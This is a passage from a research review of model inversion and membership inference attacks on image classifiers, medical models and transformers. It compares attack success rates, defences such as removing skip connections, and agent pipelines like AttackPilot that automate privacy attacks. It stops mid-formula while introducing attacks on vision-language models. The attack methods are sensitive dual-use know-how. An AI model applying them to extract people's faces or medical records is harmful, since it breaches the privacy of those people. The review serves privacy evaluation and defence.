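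How much the scores help an attacker also depends on the data. Liu and Zhu counted a success only if both the target model and an independent evaluation model named the right person. On faces, a reinforcement-learning attack that used scores succeeded for 58% of people, and BREP-MI, which did not use them, succeeded for 52%. The gap was far larger on palmprints (54% against 20%) and irises (91% against 66%). Hiding the scores would have protected many people in the palmprint system but few in the face system, at least against these two attacks.

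Quantization was a less dependable protection. When Liu and Zhu reduced the palmprint model to 8 bits, the score-based attack's success rate fell from 54% to 40%, but BREP-MI's rose from 20% to 30%. Since the model covered only 50 people, these changes amount to a drop of seven people and a rise of five.

The usual doubts about evaluation models apply to all these rates. Li and colleagues found that the evaluation model gave high confidence to some badly distorted RLB-MI pictures, which they attribute to adversarial patterns that build up over many queries. Nguyen and colleagues asked people, who preferred LOKT's pictures to BREP-MI's 64% of the time. But this comparison, like those for TL-DMI and MIDRE, only ranks the two sets of pictures.

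### How much skill does an attack take?

Most of the attacks above have public code, but someone still has to choose a generator, match the image format and tune the settings. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, automated part of this work for military testers, who worry that an enemy could capture a model along with the equipment that carries it. Their tool attacks each class repeatedly, has a vision-language model describe the resulting images, and averages four scores into a risk rating. On two older GPUs, one GMI attack on a classifier of ten everyday categories took between 12 and 48 hours, depending on its settings.

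The tool's ratings need to be read with care because they average measures that can disagree widely. On a classifier of five kinds of military vehicle, the evaluation model assigned every reconstruction to the right class, but a vision-language model picked the right label only 26% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. The tool averaged these results with two others to get 41%, which it classes as low risk. The testers also had to choose the attack and the generator themselves, so the tool reduces the labour needed more than the expertise.

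AI agents can make some of the attacker's choices. In *AttackPilot* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies only a description of the service, its address and its input and output formats. One agent decides which privacy attacks are possible, and others choose a similar public dataset and model, set the parameters, run the attacks and write a report. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the system completed every run on 20 test services, with model fees averaging $0.627.

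One of the four attacks reconstructed training data. On one classifier of small photographs, the agents' mean squared error was 0.052, slightly better than the 0.056 of a human expert who used a standard toolkit. If pixel brightness ran from 0 to 1, the agents' typical error was 23% of the full range, so neither set of reconstructions can have been close to the originals. Wu and colleagues had given the agents ready-made attack scripts, so the experiment shows that a non-expert could run a known attack but provides little evidence about whether an agent could improve one.

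*Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) goes further, with agents that propose new attack strategies, write and test the code, and store the results for the next round. But it automates membership inference, where each guess is clearly right or wrong. Model inversion is usually scored by an evaluation model, and an agent that tuned its attack against that model might learn to fool it. Still, Smith and colleagues overcame NegLS by changing a loss function and a learning rate, and an agent could easily search such settings. Neither *AttackPilot* nor *AutoMIA* demonstrates an agent adapting a model inversion attack to a particular model or defence.

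### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents the inversion of a live commercial system or a criminal use of the technique. Han and colleagues mention Amazon's face recognition service as an example of a target, but they attacked models they had trained themselves. Li and colleagues used downloaded models, and Wu and colleagues built their own web services. The 2015 attack on decision trees came closer, since users of an online service had built the trees, but it was also a research demonstration.

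The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. An attack through a paid interface leaves traces only in the provider's logs, and an attack on downloaded weights leaves none. A victim would have no obvious way to learn that someone had reconstructed their face.

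## What changes when training data are noisy, unbalanced or drawn from many sources?

Messy training data seem to make it harder to reconstruct what a class looks like, but they can leave unusual individuals more exposed. Evidence for the first effect comes from model inversion attacks on classifiers trained with few photographs per person or with partly blanked-out photographs. Most of the evidence for the second comes from membership inference, in which the attacker already has a record and only tries to learn whether the model was trained on it.

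| How real data differ | Why inversion might get harder | Why it might get easier | Direct test of inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Other people's features blur the class | The model has to memorise each mislabelled record | Only with all labels shuffled |
| Poor or incomplete images | The model sees less detail | A damaged picture stands out from the others | Blanked-out patches and deleted pixels |
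| Few records per class | The model learns less about the class | Each record has more influence | Yes, down to ten photographs per person |
| Uneven class sizes | The model learns small classes badly | The model may memorise rare records | None known |
| Varied records within a class | The class representative is a blurred average | Unusual members stand out | No controlled test known |
| Several sites or devices | A class mixes several styles of image | Records from a small site stand out | None known |
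| Mixed data types, such as a scan with a written report | The attacker has to get several parts right | One part may help the attacker guess another | None known |

### Wrong labels and few photographs

Moderate label noise should do little to protect a class and should expose the mislabelled records more. If one in ten photographs in a face collection carries a random wrong name, most photographs under each name still show the right person. The others show strangers who have little in common, so a classifier should still learn the right face. But a mislabelled photograph resembles nothing else under its name, so the classifier can fit that label only by memorising the photograph.

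No known study has tested this by running model inversion attacks at increasing shares of wrong labels. Results at the two ends of the range fit the prediction. Attacks on FaceScrub succeed although perhaps one label in twenty is wrong. When Torp and colleagues shuffled all the names, the network memorised nearly all of them and the attack failed. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how wrong labels affect membership inference, which targets single records, but not whether an attacker could reconstruct the mislabelled records.

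Label smoothing, a common remedy for noisy labels, can increase leakage. With three classes, it might replace the training target (1, 0, 0) with (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Struppek and colleagues cite earlier research in which smoothing helped when a small share of labels was wrong. They found that it also helps an attacker, most of all when there are few photographs of each person. They trained face classifiers on 10 to 50 photographs per person and ran the Plug & Play attack on each. The table gives attack accuracy as measured by the usual evaluation model.

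| Photographs per person | FaceScrub, ordinary labels | FaceScrub, smoothed labels | CelebA, ordinary labels | CelebA, smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.6% | 60.4% | 36.3% | 60.4% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 87.3% | 71.6% | 88.8% |
| 30 | 84.1% | 92.6% | 76.7% | 91.6% |
| 40 | 90.1% | 94.4% | – | – |
| 50 | 89.2% | 94.5% | – | – |

With ordinary labels, training on 10 photographs per person instead of 50 halved attack accuracy on FaceScrub, but it also cut the classifier's accuracy on unseen photographs from 92% to 66%. Smoothing the labels raised the 10-photograph classifier's accuracy to 82% but brought back much of the leakage.

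Even the classifier trained on ten photographs per person leaked a good deal of information. Struppek and colleagues trained a new network only on the reconstructions and tested it on the real training photographs. It identified the correct person, out of 530, in 38% of the photographs, compared with 59% when the target model had trained on 50 photographs per person. Some of that success may come from patterns that a network can learn but people can't see.

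Each figure comes from one attack on one model. The range goes no lower than ten photographs per person, so it doesn't cover systems that hold only one or two.

### Uneven class sizes

Struppek and colleagues used the same number of photographs of each person, whereas real collections have many records of some people or diseases and few of others. In *From Head to Tail*, Li and colleagues studied a long tail in the attacker's generated faces, not in the training data. *DiffMI* (2025) reports that an uneven mix of ages and races in the attacker's face generator lowered the attack's success by at most 1.3%.

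The rarest classes matter most, because a class may contain only one person. If only one patient in a hospital's data has a certain diagnosis, a representative of that class describes that patient. The model may have learned too little from the one record for an attack to reconstruct it, or it may have memorised the record. We can't tell which from the experiments with ten photographs per person, because every class in them was equally small.

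### Damaged and incomplete images

The defence MIDRE, which blanks out a random square of each training photograph, is the nearest thing to a test of incomplete images. *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* reports that in one set-up, blanking out 40% of every photograph cut attack accuracy from 88.67% to 27.75%, while the classifier's own accuracy rose by 1.83 points. In another, blanking out 20% cut attack accuracy by 29.2 points, and the classifier's accuracy fell by 2.76 points. The paper's explanation is that the attack produces pictures whose internal features match those of the incomplete training pictures, so the reconstructions' features differ from those of whole faces.

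Naturally poor images may protect people less than MIDRE's masking does, so a developer shouldn't count on them as a defence. MIDRE blanks out a different square each time a photograph comes up in training, while a scarf or a badly placed camera hides the same part every time. Some of the drop in attack success under MIDRE also reflects a weak attack, since the adaptive attacks of Smith and colleagues did much better against it. Leakage hardly changed when Torp and colleagues deleted nearly all the pixels before training.

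A few damaged images among many good ones may be at greater risk than the rest. *MACE* (2020) describes an image generator trained on a toy dataset in which 10% of the images were corrupted. It estimates how easily an attacker could tell that each image had been in the training data, and the corrupted images were at higher risk on average. This doesn't contradict the MIDRE result, because the model has less to learn about a class when every image is incomplete, whereas a few damaged images are outliers.

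### When all the records look alike

In a typical chest X-ray classifier, each class is a disease instead of a person, and the images look much alike. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* reports attacks on a network trained on 25,344 X-rays in 14 classes of medical findings, with up to 2,000 images per class. The paper's own attack scored 63.5% with a generator trained on X-rays from the same collection and 70.4% with one trained on X-rays from another hospital. GMI scored 13% to 14% and KEDMI 50% to 53%, while guessing would score about 7%.

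An attack succeeds here if a classifier labels the reconstruction as showing a particular disease. Radiology textbooks contain better images of the same diseases, and the score doesn't measure whether a reconstruction can be linked to a patient. The score is also uncertain because the paper seems to say that the evaluation model was trained on X-rays labelled "no finding", which couldn't have taught it to distinguish 14 findings.

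Similarity between records also makes reconstructions look more accurate than they are. An attacker who knows only the class can submit the average image of that class, which will be close to most of the records if they are much alike. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), which presents a way to find wrong labels without sharing the data, includes this baseline. It tests whether someone could rebuild an image from the message that the method sends, and measures closeness to the original by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is closer. Across 11 settings, the attack produced pictures typical of the class. They scored 12.4 decibels, slightly below the 12.6 scored by the average image of the class. Both scores correspond to a typical error of roughly a quarter of the brightness range.

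That experiment used everyday photographs and attacked a message instead of a model's weights, but the same baseline would suit medical scans. It is even more necessary for scans because good auxiliary data are easy to find. *Evaluation of Inference Attack Models for Deep Learning on Medical Data* (2020) assumes that the attacker's images follow the same distribution as the hospital's, on the grounds that radiology images usually do. If so, the attacker can produce convincing X-rays before attacking the model. A useful test would measure whether a reconstruction is closer to the targeted patient's scan than to the scans of other patients with the same diagnosis.

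### Classes with varied members

When the records in a class differ widely, a single representative may resemble none of them. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* with an objective that rewards reconstructions that are varied as well as accurate, and tested it on faces and chest X-rays. Attack accuracy doesn't measure how much of the class such an attack covers, because 50 near-identical pictures can all count as successes. Zhou and colleagues list recall, the share of the private data that an attack recovers, as a possible measure.

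The label-smoothing experiments suggest that more varied training data within a class would protect it. Smoothing makes the model's internal features for photographs of the same person more alike, and the attacks then work better. In a two-dimensional example, a simple attack ended 0.65 units from the nearest training point when the model was trained with smoothing, and 3.23 units away without it. But these experiments changed the training method, not the data. A direct test would vary the data, for example by comparing a classifier trained on passport photographs with one trained on snapshots of the same people taken over twenty years.

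### Average risk and individual risk

The average privacy risk can be low even when a few people are badly exposed. The best evidence is *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a study of seven clinical datasets that included chest X-rays, mammograms, skin and eye images, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so about half of the models had trained on any given record.

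They then calculated how well an attacker could tell the two groups of models apart from their confidence in the record's correct label. The score for a record is

Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) among models that trained on the record, where *p* is a model's confidence. The values μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for the other models, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A score of 0.5 means the attacker can only guess whether a model trained on the record, and 1 means the attacker can always tell. For example, if models trained on an X-ray typically give the correct diagnosis a confidence of 95%, other models give it 73%, and both standard deviations are 1, the score is about 0.92.

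A patient's score is the highest score among that patient's records. This slightly raises the scores of patients with many records, because one record may score high by chance. But with 200 models, the chance error in a record's score is at most about 0.04, which is far too small to raise a score from 0.5 to 0.95.

In every dataset, a small group of patients was highly vulnerable, even though the attack did little better than guessing overall. For example, if 10 patients in 10,000 have a score of 1 and the rest have 0.5, the average is 0.5005, and an auditor who saw only that average would conclude that the model was safe.

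The number of vulnerable patients grew with the size of the model. On the skin images, no record scored 0.95 or more with the smallest model, but about one in ten did with the largest. The larger models also differed in design, image size and pre-training, so size may not be the only cause.

Records from small groups were often over-represented among the most vulnerable 1%. In the emergency department data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common in that 1% as in the whole dataset, and Black patients were 31% more common. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common, although the models were trained only to predict breast density. Group size explains part of this pattern, but its correlation with risk was only weak to moderate. Other studies of medical models, reviewed in *Demographic Encoding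 is Not Exposure* (2026), have also linked memorisation to how rare and distinctive a record is.

### What this implies for inversion

In the study by Knolle and colleagues, the attacker starts with all or part of a patient's record and learns only whether the model was trained on it, without reconstructing any data. That can still be harmful, because membership of a cancer clinic's dataset reveals that someone has cancer. Knolle and colleagues leave open whether other attacks have the same unequal pattern.

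The results show that one patient's data can measurably change a model's output. Recovering that patient's record from the model requires such a change, but the change isn't enough, because detecting a record you already have is much easier than finding it among all possible images. The attack on the network with shuffled names failed, which shows how large this difference in difficulty can be.

*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) describes an effect closer to inversion. It reports that training on a patient's earlier records also shifts the model's predictions for that patient's later, unseen records, even after the patient's health has changed. In some cases, the model seems to have learned to recognise the patient instead of the disease. The paper is mainly about misdiagnosis, which can happen without an attacker. But the result also suggests that a diagnostic model can hold information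 about a person beyond what its class labels cover, which an attacker might want, though no one is known to have tried to extract it.

Removing the exposed patients may not solve the problem. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), earlier experiments found a "privacy onion effect", in which deleting the riskiest records puts previously safe ones at risk. Differential privacy lowered the risk for all patients in the tests by Knolle and colleagues. But at an epsilon of 1, some patients who had contributed several records were still more exposed than the guarantee seemed to allow, because it only covered single records.

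### Unequal risk in tables of records

*Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) provides direct evidence that model inversion on tabular data affects groups unequally. The success of attribute inference varied with sex, race, religion and occupation. In one test, the target model predicted income correctly for 92.4% of women and 81.4% of men, and the paper links this gap to the difference in how exposed the two groups were to attribute inference.

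Kabir and colleagues exploited such differences with their targeted attack, which ranks groups by how exposed they seem and guesses only about people in the top groups. They had set the correlation between the hidden attribute and the model's output for each group in their census and hospital data, but they did not alter the correlations in a third dataset, Adult. Across its occupations, the correlation between the hidden attribute and income still varied a good deal, from −0.17 to −0.55. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses on Adult, with each method choosing its own 10% of people.

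| Method | Everyone | Top 10%, chosen by occupation | Top 10%, chosen by four attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack using the model's confidence | 70.0 | 81.6 | 86.7 |
| Imputation from well-matched records | 74.5 | 81.5 | 77.9 |
| Imputation from poorly matched records | 65.1 | 65.2 | 68.7 |

The overall figure of 70% clearly understates the risk to the most exposed people, but it is less clear how much of that risk comes from the model. An attacker with well-matched records and no model did just as well when choosing by occupation. The model gave a clear advantage over such an attacker only when four attributes defined the groups.

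On the hospital data, the attack was right every time for the most exposed 1%, but the researchers had built strong correlations into some groups. The method also ranked the ten hospital groups almost exactly backwards, so an attacker would have had to know to reverse the order.

All these attacks assume that the attacker knows every attribute of a person except the hidden one, as well as the true value of what the model predicts. One version needs this information for everyone in the dataset. Kabir and colleagues call these assumptions realistic because most earlier attacks make them too, but few outsiders have such complete records. Knolle and colleagues tested membership inference with partial records. It became less accurate overall, but some emergency patients remained highly exposed to an attacker who knew only basic details such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. Nobody knows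 whether attribute inference would also remain effective with partial records.

As a defence, Kabir and colleagues also propose dropping records until the correlation is equally strong in every group. In the census data, this cut the attack's success on the most exposed state from 73.8% to 62.9%. Making a model's predictions fairer, by contrast, may increase the risk. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) studied small image classifiers trained on data with nine times as many people from one group as from the other. Correcting the resulting bias made both membership and attribute inference more successful. The paper's attack compares the predictions of the biased and corrected models, so it works best against a developer who has released both.

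### Several hospitals and several kinds of data

A privacy test can give misleading results when its data come from several sites. Knolle and colleagues attacked two chest X-ray models that anyone can download, each trained on one hospital's data. For each model, the records it had not trained on came from the other hospital. The attack scored 0.61 on one model and 0.65 on the other, but it may have succeeded partly by telling the hospitals apart rather than the patients. The researchers point out that a real attacker's records would often differ from the training data in the same way.

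A model inversion attack could go wrong in a similar way. If most of the pneumonia cases in a dataset come from one hospital's portable scanner, the reconstruction for "pneumonia" may show that scanner's typical contrast and framing. An evaluation model trained on the same records would still classify the image as pneumonia. Researchers could test for this by training one classifier on several hospitals' data, attacking it, and scoring the results separately for each hospital. Federated learning poses a different problem because the attacker sees each hospital's updates.

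Attacks are also untested on models that combine several kinds of record, such as a hospital model trained on scans, written reports and tables of laboratory results. The attacks on tables recover one missing value at a time, and the attacks on X-rays recover only an image. An attacker who already had a patient's written report could use it to narrow down what the scan shows, just as the warfarin attacker used a patient's age and dose to narrow down which gene variant the patient had.

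## Do transformers leak more than convolutional networks?

Transformers don't consistently leak more than convolutional networks. In one matched comparison, they leaked more than older convolutional networks, but so did a newer convolutional network that borrows parts of the transformer design. That comparison didn't test model inversion from a model's weights. In tests of that attack, convolutional networks differed more from each other than from MaxViT, a partly transformer-based network. Leakage seems to depend less on the architecture family than on specific design and training choices, especially shortcuts between layers and how much of the network the developer trains on private data.

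### How the two kinds of network process an image

A convolutional network slides small filters, often three pixels wide, across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge and uses the same weights at every position. Each later layer applies filters to the previous layer's responses, so deeper units depend on larger areas of the image. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes how a vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into an embedding that also records the patch's position. The transformer adds an extra embedding called the class token. In each layer, a step called attention lets every embedding take in information from the others, however far apart their patches are. The final class token determines the predicted label.

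Many networks combine features of both families. Swin is a transformer that mostly compares patches within small windows. MaxViT is a hybrid that alternates convolution with attention. ConvNeXt has no attention, but it has other features of transformers, such as cutting the image into patches at the start.

### A comparison with size and training matched

In *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared two ResNets, a standard convolutional design, with two Swin transformers of similar size. For each attack, they trained all the networks with the same recipe until each network labelled more than 99% of its training images correctly.

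The researchers ran three kinds of attack, and the table gives the results as percentages. The first was membership inference, where random guessing is right half the time. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 everyday categories. The second was attribute inference, in which the attacker tried to infer a person's race from a gender classifier's internal representation of their face. The third was gradient inversion, an attack on federated learning.

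| Network | Family | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Membership attack, CIFAR-10 | Membership attack, CIFAR-100 | Race inferred correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 82.2 | 63.9 | 87.4 | 68.5 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 83.4 | 69.0 | 93.4 | 73.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with transformer features | 82.6 | 74.7 | – | 72.0 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 83.0 | 63.2 | 86.1 | 62.9 |
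| Swin-S | Transformer | 82.6 | 64.1 | 93.6 | 73.7 |

The transformers leaked more in every pairing with a ResNet, though the gap between the two larger networks on CIFAR-10 was only about as big as the variation between runs. The transformers also leaked more under a stronger membership attack. With its threshold set to wrongly flag only one in a thousand images from outside the training set, the attack identified 31.0% of Swin-S's training images on CIFAR-100, compared with 21.3% of ResNet-101's. Overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on training images and on new ones, doesn't explain the difference. On CIFAR-100 the transformers were about three points more accurate on new images, so they overfitted slightly less.

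Zhang and colleagues matched the two families carefully, but their conditions favour memorisation. They split each collection of 60,000 images into four parts, so each target model in the table's membership tests trained on only 15,000, far fewer than developers usually use for such networks. The gender classifiers were right only about two thirds of the time, which makes them poor stand-ins for a deployed system. Using one training recipe for both families also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the recipe for the membership tests followed modern practice for transformers, and a developer would normally tune the training to the network.

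### Which parts of a transformer might leak?

Zhang and colleagues propose attention as one cause. Attention can draw on the whole image, while a convolutional filter covers only a small area, so a transformer may extract more sensitive information. But the membership attack did better against ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, than against Swin-T, so attention can't be necessary for the extra leakage.

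To find other causes, the researchers turned ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T in a series of small steps and ran gradient inversion after each one. Three changes notably increased leakage: cutting the image into patches at the start, removing some activation layers, and replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation. Activation layers apply a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero. Normalisation layers rescale the network's internal values, with batch normalisation using statistics from a batch of images and layer normalisation using statistics from a single image. Each of the three features also increased leakage when Zhang and colleagues tested them with membership and attribute inference.

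Zhang and colleagues' explanations fit gradient inversion better than model inversion. They suggest that the first layer leaks because its output still resembles the image, and that activation layers protect the image by discarding some of the information. Both explanations assume an attacker who sees something computed from the victim's own photograph. An attacker who inverts a finished classifier has only the weights, so a first layer that preserves its input does not necessarily help. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no accurate theory of these effects.

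### Removing skip connections weakens inversion

For model inversion itself, the most direct evidence about architecture concerns skip connections, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to the output. Both ResNets and transformers use them. If *z*ᵢ is the input to block *i* and *g*ᵢ is the calculation inside it, then

*z*ᵢ₊₁ = *z*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ)

and the gradient of the attacker's loss *L* passes back through the block as

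∂*L*/∂*z*ᵢ = ∂*L*/∂*z*ᵢ₊₁ · (1 + ∂*g*ᵢ/∂*z*ᵢ)

The 1 comes from the skip connection, which lets part of the gradient bypass the block unchanged and makes deep networks easier to train. *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks* (Koh, Ho and colleagues, 2024) proposes that skip connections also make these networks easier to invert.

The researchers removed the skip connections from one stage (a group of consecutive blocks) of a network at a time, trained each altered network on FaceScrub, and ran the Plug & Play attack with a generator trained on FFHQ portraits. Removing the connections from the last stage, a change they named RoLSS, usually weakened the attack most. In one set of results for ResNet-34, however, removing them from the second stage had a larger effect. The researchers left out the third stage because removing its skip connections ruined the classifier.

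| Network | Stage changed | Classifier accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Last | 94.7% → 91.4% | 90.8% → 71.9% |
| ResNet-101 | Last | 94.9% → 92.4% | 83.0% → 58.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | Last | 94.7% → 86.9% | 78.1% → 24.5% |
| DenseNet-201 | Last | 94.3% → 74.3% | 77.6% → 10.2% |
| MaxViT | First | 96.9% → 95.1% | 80.8% → 25.2% |

The change reduced accuracy most in the DenseNets, which concatenate a block's input with its output instead of adding the two. DenseNet-201 then misidentified a quarter of the people it should have recognised, which makes it hardly a useful classifier. The ResNets lost two or three points and MaxViT lost less than two.

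Less accurate classifiers tend to leak less anyway, so Koh and colleagues also compared versions of each network saved at points in training where their accuracy was the same. The drop in attack accuracy was then about 10 to 15 points for most of the ResNets, 30 to 35 for the DenseNets and 30 for MaxViT. MaxViT's drop was 56 points without this control, so more than half of it remained. A plain vision transformer also became harder to invert. In both transformers, the researchers could remove skip connections only from the first stage, because removing later ones made the classifiers very inaccurate. These tests therefore don't show whether the last stage matters most in transformers too.

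When Koh and colleagues scaled the shortcut in ResNet-101's last stage by a factor between 0 and 1 instead of deleting it, larger factors restored more of the classifier's accuracy and made the attack more successful. The same attack reached 49% to 56% accuracy against VGG networks, which have no skip connections and whose classifier accuracy was about 94%.

### Why does the removal work?

The gradient explanation is incomplete, because the final pictures for the altered ResNet-101 got scores close to 1 from the target model, just as they did for the original. A blocked gradient should have stopped the search at pictures with low scores. The evaluation model, however, assigned the altered network's pictures to the right person less often. Removing the connections may have changed what the network learned, or made it confident about a wider range of faces, as some other defences do.

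RepVGG, a convolutional design, trains with skip connections, then merges each block's parallel branches into one filter that computes exactly the same output. The deployed network has no skip connections, but its gradient with respect to the image is unchanged. In a test on one network, the attack scored 85.2% before the merge and 86.1% after it. A developer who inspected only the deployed network's design would miss the training history that affects its leakage.

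Koh and colleagues used the standard attack settings throughout, so an adaptive attack might recover part of what their defence hides. An attacker could also invert a surrogate model, as SMILE does, and give the surrogate ordinary skip connections.

Tests with a different judge suggest that removing skip connections has a smaller benefit. When Ho and colleagues retested ResNet-101, removing the last stage's skip connections roughly halved the evaluation model's acceptance rate but cut Gemini's by only about a third. A version trained for five rounds with the connections and 95 without them did about one point better with Gemini and lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. However, the evaluation model's acceptance rate for that version was 42.52% in the retest and 77.26% in the original paper, though both report the same classifier accuracy. Gaps of that size make small differences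 between architectures hard to trust.

For MaxViT, Koh and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk which of two reconstructions looked more like the target. People chose the one from the original network 69.5% of the time. This agrees with the attack scores, but it only ranks the two networks, as do similar comparisons for other defences.

### The ranking changes with the judge

Whether MaxViT looks safer than a ResNet also depends on the choice of judge. All the networks below were trained on FaceScrub and attacked with Plug & Play using an FFHQ generator.

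| Target model | Accepted by the evaluation model | Accepted by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| ResNet-101 | 84.69% | 28.68% |
| ResNet-152 | 86.84% | 30.26% |
| DenseNet-121 | 72.41% | 27.43% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 83.37% | 47.18% |
| MaxViT | 79.48% | 30.19% |

MaxViT leaks 12 points less than ResNet-18 when measured by the evaluation model, but about 2 points more when measured by Gemini. The 2-point difference is too small to show that MaxViT leaks more, because Ho and colleagues found that rewording the question to Gemini changed its acceptance rate by about 3 points. The two networks are best treated as tied.

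One possible reason for the reversal is that the evaluation model, InceptionV3, is convolutional. Misleading patterns from an attack on one convolutional network may transfer more easily to another than patterns from an attack on a hybrid. In the control experiment, MaxViT, the second evaluation model, accepted fewer of the failed reconstructions from ResNet-18 than InceptionV3 did. DenseNet-121 doesn't fit this explanation, because it is also convolutional, yet InceptionV3 accepted a smaller share of failed reconstructions from it than from MaxViT.

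MobileNet-V2 is the outlier. Gemini accepted nearly half of the reconstructions from it, although the evaluation model ranked it below all three ResNets. The cause is unknown, and the figure comes from a single set-up. The test is worth repeating because developers use MobileNets on phones, where an attacker may be able to extract the weights.

### Pretraining and frozen layers

For most target models in these experiments, the developer first trains the network on a large public collection such as ImageNet, which has over a million labelled photographs, then continues training it on the private photographs. This second step, called fine-tuning, ordinarily changes every layer. With TL-DMI, the developer freezes the early layers before fine-tuning.

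*Model Inversion Robustness*, which introduced TL-DMI, hypothesizes that a model holds less private information when fewer of its weights are trained on private data. To choose which layers to freeze, the paper uses Fisher information, which here measures how sensitive a loss is to each layer's weights. It does this for the usual classification loss and for an inversion loss, which is the distance between a reconstruction's internal features and the average features of the target person's private photographs. The early layers mattered most for inversion and the last layers for classification, so freezing the early layers should hinder the attacker while reducing the classifier's accuracy only slightly. In the paper's tests, fine-tuning fewer weights lowered attack accuracy, even among equally accurate classifiers.

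The weak step in this argument is inferring that weights store private data because the loss is sensitive to them. A change to an early filter affects every later layer, so the loss can be very sensitive to weights that contain nothing private. Early layers mostly detect edges and blobs of colour, which is why they work on new data without retraining.

The defence also looks weaker in later tests, since it barely lowered Gemini's acceptance rate and adaptive attacks did much better against it. Ho and colleagues suggest that the evaluation model's rate fell much more than Gemini's because the evaluation model, whose layers all learned from the private data, no longer shares enough features with the partly frozen target to make the same mistakes. Freezing layers may still help a little, but the share of weights trained on private data is a poor measure of how much those weights reveal.

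*Model Inversion Robustness* reports that the defence can work better when the public and private images are less alike. A face recognition company may therefore get less protection if it starts from a network trained on other people's faces than if it starts from one trained on ImageNet.

### Large pretrained encoders and pure transformers

An extreme form of freezing is now common. A developer downloads a large pretrained encoder, often a vision transformer, and trains only a final layer on private data. The encoder turns an image *x* into an embedding *e*(*x*), and the final layer computes the score for class *y* as

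*w*_*y* · *e*(*x*) + *b*_*y*

where *w*_*y* is a list of weights and *b*_*y* is a single number. Only these values come from the private photographs. But when each class is one person, *w*_*y* points towards embeddings that distinguish that person from the others. An attacker who has both parts can search for a face whose embedding matches it, so a class representative may survive even though the encoder never saw the private data. A public encoder also helps an attacker who can only query the service, because most of the network is then available to download.

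Individual training images may be at risk too. *Privacy Preserving Properties of Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) describes earlier work that adapted training-data reconstruction to the embedding spaces of DINO-ViT and CLIP, two large pretrained models. The method produces many candidate reconstructions and uses clustering to identify the good ones without access to the original dataset.

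Suhail and Sethi's study compares a convolutional network and a pure vision transformer with a simpler fully connected network. The attacker has no auxiliary data and trains a generator to produce images that the classifier treats like training data: the classifier labels them confidently, gives them the same label when they change slightly, and would barely need to adjust its weights to fit them better. Suhail and Sethi then measure how closely the generated images resemble real training images. The classifiers are tiny, with three attention layers in the transformer and three convolutional layers in the convolutional network, and the data are digits, clothes and everyday objects. A ranking from such a test would be weak evidence about a large face classifier.

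Gradient-based inversion also works on larger pure transformers. *Patch Rebirth* (2025) inverts DeiT models, a family of vision transformers, up to ten times as fast as an older method. It makes synthetic images for training other networks, so it doesn't measure whether anyone's private data can be recognised. Still, it shows that we can't assume attackers lack efficient tools for transformers.

None of these studies settles whether transformers leak more than convolutional networks under model inversion. A direct test would compare a pure transformer with a convolutional network, both pretrained on the same public data and trained to the same accuracy on the same faces. Researchers would tune the attack separately to each network, then have people or an evaluation model unlike either network assess the results.

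### Should a threat model name the architecture?

A threat model should name the exact network, because "transformer" is too broad to be useful. By Gemini's judgement, the convolutional networks in the table range from 27% to 47%, and MaxViT falls inside that range. The label also doesn't specify whether the developer removed skip connections, which public model they started from, or which layers they trained on private data. An attacker who has the weights can usually work out the architecture and adapt to it, so the developer gains little by keeping it secret.

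The developer should attack the finished model instead of relying on results for its architecture family. If a full attack would take too many resources, the model's accuracy on images with small adversarial changes is a better-supported warning sign than whether it uses attention, though the evidence comes mainly from convolutional face classifiers.

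## Can vision-language models and language models be inverted?

Researchers have inverted both kinds of model in the laboratory, though usually to recover different things. They reconstruct training images from vision-language models, much as they do from face classifiers, but they mostly invert language models to recover the prompt, which is the text someone has just given the model. An attacker who wants a language model's training text can more easily get the model to repeat what it has memorised.

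### Why an answer in words needs a new objective

A vision-language model usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into embeddings, a small network called the projector converts these into the form the language model uses for text, and the language model combines them with the user's question to write an answer. The language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the image, the question and the answer so far.

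The standard attack raises a classifier's score for one name, but a vision-language model has no such score. A name like "Candace Cameron Bure" takes several tokens, and the picture has to make each of them likely. If *t* is the question, G(*w*) is the generated picture and *y*₁ to *y*ₘ are the tokens of the name, the probability of the whole answer is

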